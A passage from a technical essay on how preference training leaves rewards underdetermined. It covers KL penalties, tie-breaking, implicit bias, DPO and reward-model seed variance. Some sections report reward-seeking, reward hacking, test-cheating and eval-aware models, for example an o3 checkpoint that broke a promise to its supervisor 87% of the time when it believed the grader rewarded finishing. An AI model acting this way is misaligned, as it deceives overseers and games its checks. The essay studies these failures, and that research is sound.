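The penalty also raises the reward at which C becomes as likely as A. The reference policy gives A 4.5 times as often as C, so the two are equally likely at c = 1 + β log 4.5, which is about 2.5 for β = 1 and 1.75 for β = 0.5. Between c = 1 and that value, C has the higher reward but the policy still gives A more often.

The penalised policy is stable because the penalty limits the effect of small reward changes. If no reward changes by more than ε, each term exp(r/β) changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/β), and so does the normaliser Z(x). The probability of any response therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). For ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.22 when β = 1 but nearly 500 million when β = 0.01, which is too large to give any practical protection. At β = 0.01, the probability of C rises from 10% to 90% as c increases from about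 0.99 to 1.04, which is almost as abrupt as the original jump.

Xu proves the corresponding result for entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading the policy's probability over many actions. The bonus makes the policy a Lipschitz continuous function of the reward, but it also makes the policy more random and lowers the reward it obtains. For a single choice among finitely many responses, an entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so the calculation above also applies.

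The penalised optimum falls short of the highest reward by at most β log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy gives the best response. This is because a policy that always gives the best response has a penalty of β log(1/p), and the penalised optimum must do at least as well after subtracting its own penalty, which cannot be negative. In the example with c = 3, the best response is C and p = 0.1. The bound is 2.3 for β = 1 and 1.15 for β = 0.5, and the actual shortfalls are 1.03 and 0.18. A larger β therefore makes the policy steadier but increases its shortfall, especially if the reference policy rarely gives the best response.

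These shortfalls assume that the learned reward is correct. Suppose instead that C's true reward is −2 and the reward model gives it 3. The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.25. Training without a penalty lowers this average to −2. Training with β = 0.5 lowers it to −1.75, and training with β = 1 lowers it to −0.76. Even with β = 5, the trained policy averages 0.16, slightly worse than before training.

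The opposite mistake, underestimating C's reward, has a less dramatic effect. If C's true reward is 3 but the reward model gives it −2, training with β = 1 produces a policy with an expected true reward of 0.749, compared with 0.750 for the reference policy. The gain from choosing A more often almost exactly offsets the loss from choosing C less often. Training with the correct reward would have raised the expected reward to 1.97. In both cases, the penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward model but provides no information about C's true reward.

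Xu also describes the penalty as a tie-breaker, because it favours the tied policy closest to the reference policy. At c = 1, as β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches one that gives A 81.8% of the time and C 18.2%, which are their reference probabilities rescaled to exclude B. This is sensible if the reference policy is a good guide to which tied response people would want. This split also requires an exact tie, because if c is even slightly above 1, the policy approaches one that always gives C.

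### Constants cancel, but scale does not

The stability bound above overstates the effect of some errors because per-prompt constants cancel in the penalised policy. For example, a reward model that scores every response to a prompt 5 too high has a large error by the bound's measure, but produces exactly the right policy for that prompt.

The scale of the rewards affects the policy. With c = 3 and β = 1, doubling every reward raises C from 55% to 91%, just as halving β does.

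The scale of the fitted reward can change even when people's values do not. Suppose clearer instructions make annotators more consistent, so A's win rate over B rises from 73.1% to 88.1%. The fitted reward gap between A and B doubles, and the policy moves further from the reference at the same β.

### Rewards added to break ties

Developers can use the instability at ties. Xu proves that if two actions tie in some state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward function can make either one strictly better than the other. A small bonus for answers in the requested format or a small penalty for length can break ties this way. Suppose a model can solve a mathematics problem correctly in 200 tokens or in 2,000, and both solutions receive a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.00001 per token changes the rewards to 0.998 and 0.980. If nothing else affects the choice, the best policy now always gives the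 short solution.

How well this works depends on the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the difference of 0.018 multiplies the odds of the short solution over the long one by only about 1.2. A developer who wants a decisive change needs a larger bonus, which may also outweigh differences in quality. Xu's proposition also applies to accidental changes, so a small error in a reward model that favours flattery can settle a tie between a flattering answer and a plain one.

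Many such ties arise because the training reward omits something the developer cares about. Xu writes the true reward as the sum of the training reward and a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward but reaches a state where some action is also optimal for that reward and does better on the missing part than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy then earns less true reward than it could. For example, if only the final answer earns reward, a model can guess the answer and then invent a derivation. A sound derivation would earn the same amount, so the training reward does not favour it.

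The same question arises for the language in which a model reasons. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checkers, usually scores only the answer. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RLVR permits the language of the chain of thought to drift without limit towards unusual or apparently nonsensical text, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of reasoning task, where the original model could not produce the target behaviour.

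Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. On hard new tasks, then, readable and unreadable reasoning are not exactly tied, and a developer who insists on readable reasoning may have to accept worse performance. If the two always earned the same reward, a tiny bonus for readable text would solve the problem without reducing performance.

Xu's theorems are sound within their assumptions, but they describe exact optima. The evidence that ties explain how real models behave is weaker. Much of it consists of other researchers' findings on deceptive reasoning, ignored instructions and persuasive but wrong answers, which Xu reinterprets in terms of ties and missing rewards. Those studies were not designed to test this explanation against others.

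Xu adds perturbation experiments on models trained with several reward models at once. In the accompanying theory, the combined signal is a weighted average of the separate rewards, with weights that depend on the prompt but not on the rewards. Such experiments can show that a trained policy is sensitive to small changes in its rewards. To show that ties cause this sensitivity, they would also need to find that the policy shifts more on prompts where responses were nearly tied than on prompts with a clear winner. Repeated runs with unchanged rewards also matter, because training is random and can produce different policies from the same rewards.

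### A formal argument that needs a rule for ties

A mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent may leave the outcome undefined until the modeller specifies how ties are broken. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) face this problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed consequentialist reward function tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about the true reward.

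In one theoretical setup, the agent knows its environment and picks a policy that maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. A list fixed in advance numbers all the probability distributions over outcomes that any policy could produce in any environment. When policies tie for the highest proxy reward, the agent chooses one whose distribution has the lowest number. If several of them share that distribution, it chooses the one that comes first on a similar list of policies.

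If a proxy gives every outcome a reward of 0, every policy ties. A tie-breaking rule that could depend on the true reward could then select the best policy, and the agent would perform perfectly with a proxy that contained no information. An argument about how much information a safe proxy must contain would then fail. Breaking ties with a list fixed in advance prevents this.

The order of the lists also matters. If the list of policies came before the list of outcomes, an agent with the all-zero proxy would follow the same policy in every environment. Marklund and colleagues regard a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment as useless but benign, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. Under their rule, the agent instead uses its knowledge of the environment to bring about the achievable distribution with the lowest number, even though the proxy rates all outcomes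 equally. The all-zero proxy is therefore not an obvious exception to their conclusion.

This behaviour comes from the tie-breaking rule, not the reward. A KL penalty would break the same tie differently, because when rewards are equal, the penalised optimum is the reference policy. If the proxy has few ties, the rule has little effect, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

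### Policies that tie only on the training inputs

If a reward function is correct and two policies tie under it on every input, they are equally good. But training scores policies only on the training inputs. Two policies that behave identically on those inputs get the same reward and KL penalty, even if they behave quite differently on other inputs. Neither the reward nor the penalty breaks this tie, so the policy's behaviour on new inputs depends on how the network generalises.

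Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy remains competent on new inputs but pursues an unintended goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example from 2022, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Running right and seeking the coin therefore earned the same reward.

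This failure can happen even when the reward function is correct, so collecting more human comparisons would not have prevented it. Putting the coin in different places during training would have distinguished the two policies.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI study a tie that is harder to break, between a reward-seeking model and one that simply does what its developers intend. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The two models behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More varied training tasks may not separate them, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

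A model can seek reward without reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it only because a grader would probably notice. Other motives would fit the same training record. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that might want each of their actions to be reinforced, or might want to be deployed, whatever reward they receive.

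To tell these policies apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and training manuals, written as if some claim were true. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. For instance, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. If f is a feature of the code, the measure is

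The difference is the rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the opposite, minus the rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and users prefer f.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposing preference is essential because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others shared it. A model that wrote what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please users.

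The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. For this, they trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and evaluated them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on one task involving a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

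They then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

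The late model's 87% was close to its rate before the extra training, so the large gap arose mainly because the model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test with such a grader would have made this model look trustworthy.

The method performed fairly well on models whose motives the researchers had chosen. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every version sided with the party it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version being weakly trained and the original model already leaning towards the grader.

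They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

These results are good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint was more sensitive to beliefs about its grader than the early one. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because they come from a single training run. The tasks were also mostly short, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

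*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The project found no preference for the grader like the one seen in the late o3 checkpoint.

The result counts against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, but it is also possible that the documents did not change its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous, because they had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results.

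RLVR seems to have affected how Olmo models reason about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only by about three weeks of RLVR. The version with more training mentions about twice as often that it may be in an evaluation. A model can recognize a test without aiming to satisfy the grader, so this finding does not contradict the failed replication.

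Explaining why o3 and Olmo 3 differed would require knowing which training pressures favour reward-seeking over other policies that earn the same reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

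## Which reward function ordinary training picks

Training always settles on some value of c, but the rule that selects it is usually unstated. The rule depends on details such as an extra term in the loss, how the model represents responses, the starting weights, the optimiser and when training stops.

### Fixing the constant

Some developers do state one part of the rule. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove it by penalising the sum of the two rewards in each pair. The quantity to minimise becomes

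−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + η (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

where η is a small positive number. For A and B, the win rate sets the gap at 1 and the penalty sets the sum at 0, so r(A) = 0.5 and r(B) = −0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues needed this because they combined several reward models, for example by taking the median score, which means nothing if each model measures from a different zero. Earlier work, according to Rafailov and colleagues, shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero.

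The penalty can also slightly change the gaps between rewards. If annotators compare B with C as well, both sums can be zero only if r(A) = r(C), so the penalty pulls the rewards of A and C a little closer together. If nobody compares C with anything, the penalty doesn't involve C, so the gap between B and C remains unconstrained.

Use of the penalty varies. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, it is optional and off by default (*TRL documentation*). *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it in a reward model for mathematical reasoning and credits it with separating good responses from bad ones more clearly. *BaseReward* (2025) tests it at several strengths in a reward model that also handles images, and leaves it out of the default recipe. The choice matters little for a developer with a single reward model, since the constant doesn't affect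 the KL-penalised policy.

### A linear reward model

The choice of c affects the policy, and a linear model can show how training makes that choice. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights w₁ and w₂. The features are (0, 0) for B, (1, 0) for A and (2, 1) for C. Then r(B) = 0, r(A) = w₁ and r(C) = 2w₁ + w₂. The 73.1% win rate sets w₁ to 1, but w₂ does not appear in the loss, so c = 2 + w₂ can take any value.

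A common way to choose among equally good weights is to take those with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. Here that gives w₂ = 0 and c = 2, so C is the best response.

Gradient descent can produce a different reward function. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the features of the two compared responses. A and B differ by (1, 0), so w₂ never changes. If it starts at −2, it stays there, which makes c = 0 and A the best response. The data and the loss are the same as with the smallest-norm weights, but with β = 1 the policy gives C 30.6% of the time under the smallest-norm weights and 5.6% of the time when w₂ = −2.

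With a random start, the choice depends on chance. If a developer draws the starting value of w₂ from a standard normal distribution, it falls below −1 in about 16% of runs. A receives the highest reward in those runs, and C does in the rest.

Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that, in linear regression, gradient descent with very small steps ends at the best fit closest to its starting point. The example follows this general rule, since (1, −2) is the closest point to a start of (0, −2) among all weights with w₁ = 1. Gradient descent reaches the smallest-norm solution when it starts from zero.

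Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, gradually removes the influence of the initial weights. If it shrinks w₂ by 0.1% per step, w₂ takes about 690 steps to go from −2 to −1, where C overtakes A. A would therefore score higher than C after 500 steps, but lower after 1,000.

The smallest norm is not a neutral choice either, because the reward function it picks depends on how the features are coded. Suppose a developer subtracts three times the second feature from the first. A and B keep their values, while C changes from (2, 1) to (−1, 1). The model can still represent exactly the same reward functions, but the smallest-norm weights are again (1, 0), and they now give c = −1. In a real reward model, the pretrained language model supplies the features, so pretraining influences which reward function is picked.

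The optimiser matters too. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Suppose A differs from B by (1, 0.1) and C differs from B by (0, 2), with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second and ends near (0.99, 0.10), which puts C about 0.2 above B. Adam moves both weights equally and ends near (0.91, 0.91), which puts C about 1.8 above B. A is 1 above B in both cases, so A scores highest under gradient descent and C scores highest under Adam.

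### When the model can fit every label

In these examples, annotators had judged the same pair many times and disagreed. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, and a large model may be able to predict every label correctly. If it can, the data are separable and no finite weights minimise the loss, just as no finite reward gap does when A wins every comparison with B.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. For a linear model, the weights after t steps are

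w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest-norm weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of ŵ from any starting point if the step size is small enough. The theorem covers models without a constant term, which suits reward models because a constant cancels in every comparison.

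Once a pair has a large gap d, its contribution to the loss gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−d). So late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, and gradient descent keeps widening those gaps.

Repeated labels eventually stop affecting which reward function training picks. Suppose annotators prefer A to B once and D, a response with features (0, 1), to B once. The maximum-margin weights ŵ are then (1, 1), which give C three times the reward of A. A hundred more labels for A over B would not change ŵ, because they repeat a requirement that ŵ already meets.

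If the only label is a single preference for A over B, and w₂ starts at −2, then w₁ keeps growing and C overtakes A when w₁ passes 2. In the earlier case, with many conflicting labels about the same two responses and a 73.1% win rate, w₁ stopped at 1, so A stayed ahead of C.

C can take a long time to overtake A. If w₁ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, it takes about 84 steps. If w₂ starts at −10 instead, it takes about 220,000 steps, because w₁ grows only logarithmically. In general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, so the loss can be almost zero while the reward function is still changing.

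The stopping rule is therefore part of the tie-breaking rule. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epoch 50 and the end, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights raised the probabilities it assigned to its remaining wrong answers. A developer who stops training a reward model at the lowest held-out loss may therefore get a different reward function from one who stops at the highest accuracy. Longer training also widens the gaps between rewards, which affects the policy in the same way as lowering β.

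### How far this carries over to deep networks

These results apply directly if a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only its final linear layer with gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues extend them to training any one layer of a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, provided the loss approaches zero and the units stop switching between zero and positive output. This extension rarely applies to reward models because developers usually train all the layers.

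Vardi describes a weaker result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. If gradient descent with very small steps reaches a low enough loss, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem. A stationary point meets the basic conditions for an optimum but might not be even a local optimum. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are generally not homogeneous, and in 2022 Vardi wrote that their bias was not well understood. Language models have skip connections, so we can't use these theorems to predict the c that a real reward model will learn.

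Architecture can change which reward function training picks, even in simple networks. Vardi discusses linear networks in which each layer only rescales each feature separately. These networks compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but with two layers, gradient descent moves toward the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights rather than the sum of their squares. Suppose annotators prefer A to B once, and A's features exceed B's by (1, 0.8). The maximum-margin weights are about (0.61, 0.49) for the ordinary model and (1, 0) for the two-layer network. A response with a value of 1 on the second feature and 0 on the first would score 0.49 under the ordinary model and 0 under the two-layer network.

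The starting weights can also matter more than the limit theorems imply. In these layered networks, if the starting weights are large and training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, the bias is again towards a small sum of squares.

### Near-duplicate responses

Developers can also penalise the rewards themselves. Regularised maximum likelihood adds (λ/2) times the sum of r² over all responses to the loss, which makes the minimum unique. If every response has its own freely adjustable reward and λ is tiny, the example gives r(A) = 0.5, r(B) = −0.5 and r(C) = 0. A is then the best response, whereas choosing the smallest weights in the linear model made C the best.

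The unique minimum still depends on which responses are in the dataset. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if the change in learned rewards from adding a response shrinks to zero as that response approaches an existing one. They prove that regularised maximum likelihood is not robust in this sense, even when the win rates in the data are exactly right.

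The failure is easiest to see when annotators disagree in a way that no single Bradley-Terry reward function can fit. The fitted rewards then rank responses by their average win rate against the others in the dataset. Suppose E beats F 65% of the time and G 60% of the time, while F beats G 85% of the time. E averages 62.5% and F averages 60%, so E gets the highest reward. If a near-copy of G joins the dataset, E's average falls to 61.7% and F's rises to 68.3%, so F gets the highest reward even though nobody's preferences have changed.

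Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. G and its near-copy split roughly the weight that G had alone, so E stays ahead. They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change only gradually as the features of a response change.

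The case study used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three kinds of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Standard training gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance, but after near-duplicates were added to the data, it gave the highest to descriptions about art. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates.

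The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it was built to do so, and the paper draws no conclusion about how common clones are in practice. The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas annotators often see a newly generated response only once. The weights also depend on how distance between texts is measured and on what counts as a possible response.

The repair also makes an assumption about unseen responses. Procaccia and colleagues show that it approximates training on every possible response, with the nearest response in the dataset standing in for each missing one. C would in effect be given the win rates of A or B, whichever it resembled more.

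### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still has to settle what happens to C. Taking logarithms of the formula for the KL-penalised policy gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Rafailov and colleagues substitute what remains into the usual loss. This is the implicit reward,

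r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

and DPO adjusts the policy until the differences in r̂ predict the annotators' choices.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form r̂. Each class contains only one because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so DPO fixes the free constant automatically. With c = 2 and β = 1, for example, the implicit rewards are 0.12 for A, −0.88 for B and 1.12 for C, which preserves the gaps.

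Different values of c belong to different equivalence classes, and the DPO loss does not distinguish between them. With β = 1, fitting the data requires only that A be 2.72 times as likely as B. If C has probability p, then A has probability 0.731(1 − p) and B has probability 0.269(1 − p), and the loss is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, p = 1%, 10% and 99% correspond to c of about −1.8, 0.6 and 7.4.

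Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both compared responses leaves the loss unchanged, which *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls likelihood underdetermination. For example, if A and B are the compared responses, a policy could cut both to a tenth of their probabilities, from 90% in total to 9%, and give C the other 91% without changing the loss.

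The value of c that gradient descent reaches depends on how the policy represents responses. Suppose each response has its own logit, an adjustable score that the model exponentiates and rescales to get a probability. Starting from the reference policy with β = 1, DPO raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability falls from 10% to 9.0%, which corresponds to c = 0.5.

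If the changes to the logits instead depend on the two features of the linear example, raising A's logit raises C's by twice as much, so c = 2 and C's probability rises to 30.6%. Here w₂ starts at zero because DPO normally starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero. A reward model, by contrast, has a new output layer that needs separate starting weights.

### DPO optima that favour unseen responses

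With a single label per pair, DPO has no finite solution either, and it leaves even more undetermined. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) considers a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. It proves that a policy minimises the DPO loss if it drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and keeps that of every chosen response above zero. If the only label ranks A above B, a policy that gives A 0.1% of the time and an unlabelled response C 99.9% of the time does as well on this loss as one that nearly always gives A. A larger β can slow training but does not rule out such solutions.

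Bad optima exist, but training may not find them. With separate logits, gradient descent on that one label would raise A's probability towards 100%. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study a bag-of-words policy, which chooses each word independently, and prove that gradient descent can fail badly there.

Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and an annotator prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the other two scores unchanged, so the policy predicts the annotator's choice more and more confidently. Each three-word text starts with a probability of 1.6%. Once the score of "cat" has risen by 3 and that of "dog" has fallen by 3, the probability of the preferred sentence has dropped to 0.2%, while that of "cat cat cat" has risen to 75%.

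Language models are much less crude, but experiments have found related effects. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small language model, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can both fall even as the gap between them widens. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that probability can move to responses outside the training distribution. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chosen responses became more likely, but so did other responses that had been likely before DPO. The DPO loss is compatible with all of these outcomes.

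Fisch and colleagues propose training an explicit reward model and then fitting the differences in implicit reward to its scores. Those scores are finite, so the objective no longer pushes probabilities to zero. The pairs used at this stage need no human labels, so they can include C. The policy then learns its value of c from the reward model, so reward model training again breaks the tie.

They also consider adding a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two policies in the usual KL penalty. This penalty becomes large when the policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy gives often, and they show that adding it amounts to a form of pessimism. When the A-B win rate is 73.1%, a very weak version selects the solution in which C keeps its reference probability of exactly 10%, so c is about 0.6.

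Fisch and colleagues tested their methods by altering the share of comparisons in which the longer of two summaries won. Their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data.

### When two-stage RLHF and DPO choose differently

DPO and two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model first, can choose different policies even when the data cover every response. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, and scores each method by the true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy, both methods reach that policy. Their results differ when one of the models is too limited to do so.

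| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better |

Two-stage RLHF has the advantage when only the policy is limited, because it can use the true rewards to find the best available policy. DPO finds the available policy that best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the best one.

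Suppose annotators do compare C, and its true reward is −10. The policy has one adjustable number, θ. Before rescaling, it multiplies the reference probability of A by e^θ and that of C by e^(2θ), so it cannot raise A's probability relative to B's without raising C's even more. With β = 1, the RLHF policy produces C 2.6% of the time and the DPO policy 7.6%. The true reward after the KL penalty is −0.11 for RLHF and −0.35 for DPO.

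DPO does worse here because 69% of the pairs with two different responses compare A with B, and those pairs favour a higher θ. The comparisons with C favour a lower θ, but C loses almost every comparison whether its reward is −10 or −20, so the DPO loss is almost the same for both rewards.

If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage because it can fit the optimal policy directly, whereas RLHF optimises the wrong reward function. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and a version of DPO that collects comparisons of the current policy's responses during training can beat both. When only the policy is limited, this version cannot always match RLHF.

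Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how good the finished response is likely to be. The function the policy must learn therefore combines the reward with the reference policy's behavior, and can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

They quantify this for a task with two-token responses, in which the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features can achieve an error of about k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n once n is at least about d². If d is 10,000 and k is 10, k log d / n is about a hundred times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. The advantage comes from deliberately breaking ties in favor of rewards that use few features,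 and it depends on the true reward being that simple.

The proven guarantee is weaker for methods that developers could run at scale. Finding the best k features exactly can require searching an enormous number of combinations. For a faster method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove an error bound of about √(k log d / n). When n is at least d², this bound is no smaller than d/n, so it does not show an advantage over DPO in the range where their lower bound applies.

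Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and treated another trained model as the true reward. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than DPO when they froze layers of the policy and worse when they froze most of the reward model. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separately trained reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

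## Experiments with reward models that are equally accurate

If details of training decide the value of c, reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree on held-out comparisons but disagree on responses unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023. At each model size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

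The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The models differed much more when choosing among new responses. In best-of-n sampling, a policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The table shows how often two reward models selected the same response out of 16. Random selection would produce a match 6% of the time.

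| Task and size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Two models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, but less so as they got larger.

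Models can differ in their top choice without one choice being worse, since several of the 16 responses may be almost equally good. The scores are therefore more informative than the choices alone. When a 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the selected one. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same selected summaries an average of only 2.35. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore also appeared in the other models' scores, and the rest depended on which model made the selection. The free constant for each prompt cannot explain the difference, because subtracting the score of a random summary for the same prompt cancels it.

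Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same one. Training had moved the policy towards responses whose scores depended more on the seed.

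This is direct evidence that the comparisons and the training procedure together leave the reward underdetermined. It does not show which of the 25 models, if any, is right about a disputed summary, or how much of the disagreement would remain with unlimited data. Some of the disagreement may come from having too few comparisons of familiar responses, and some from responses unlike any in the dataset.

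Newer reward models also vary with the seed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five training runs of one reward model with different seeds. The overall benchmark score varied by about one percentage point, but the score on one part of the benchmark varied by about seven. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten small output layers trained on the same data on top of a single two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. But raw scores include the free constant for each prompt, so this figure may overstate the disagreement that would affect a policy.

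### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and scored each response by the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation of the five scores. Some ensembles used five pretraining seeds, while others used one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

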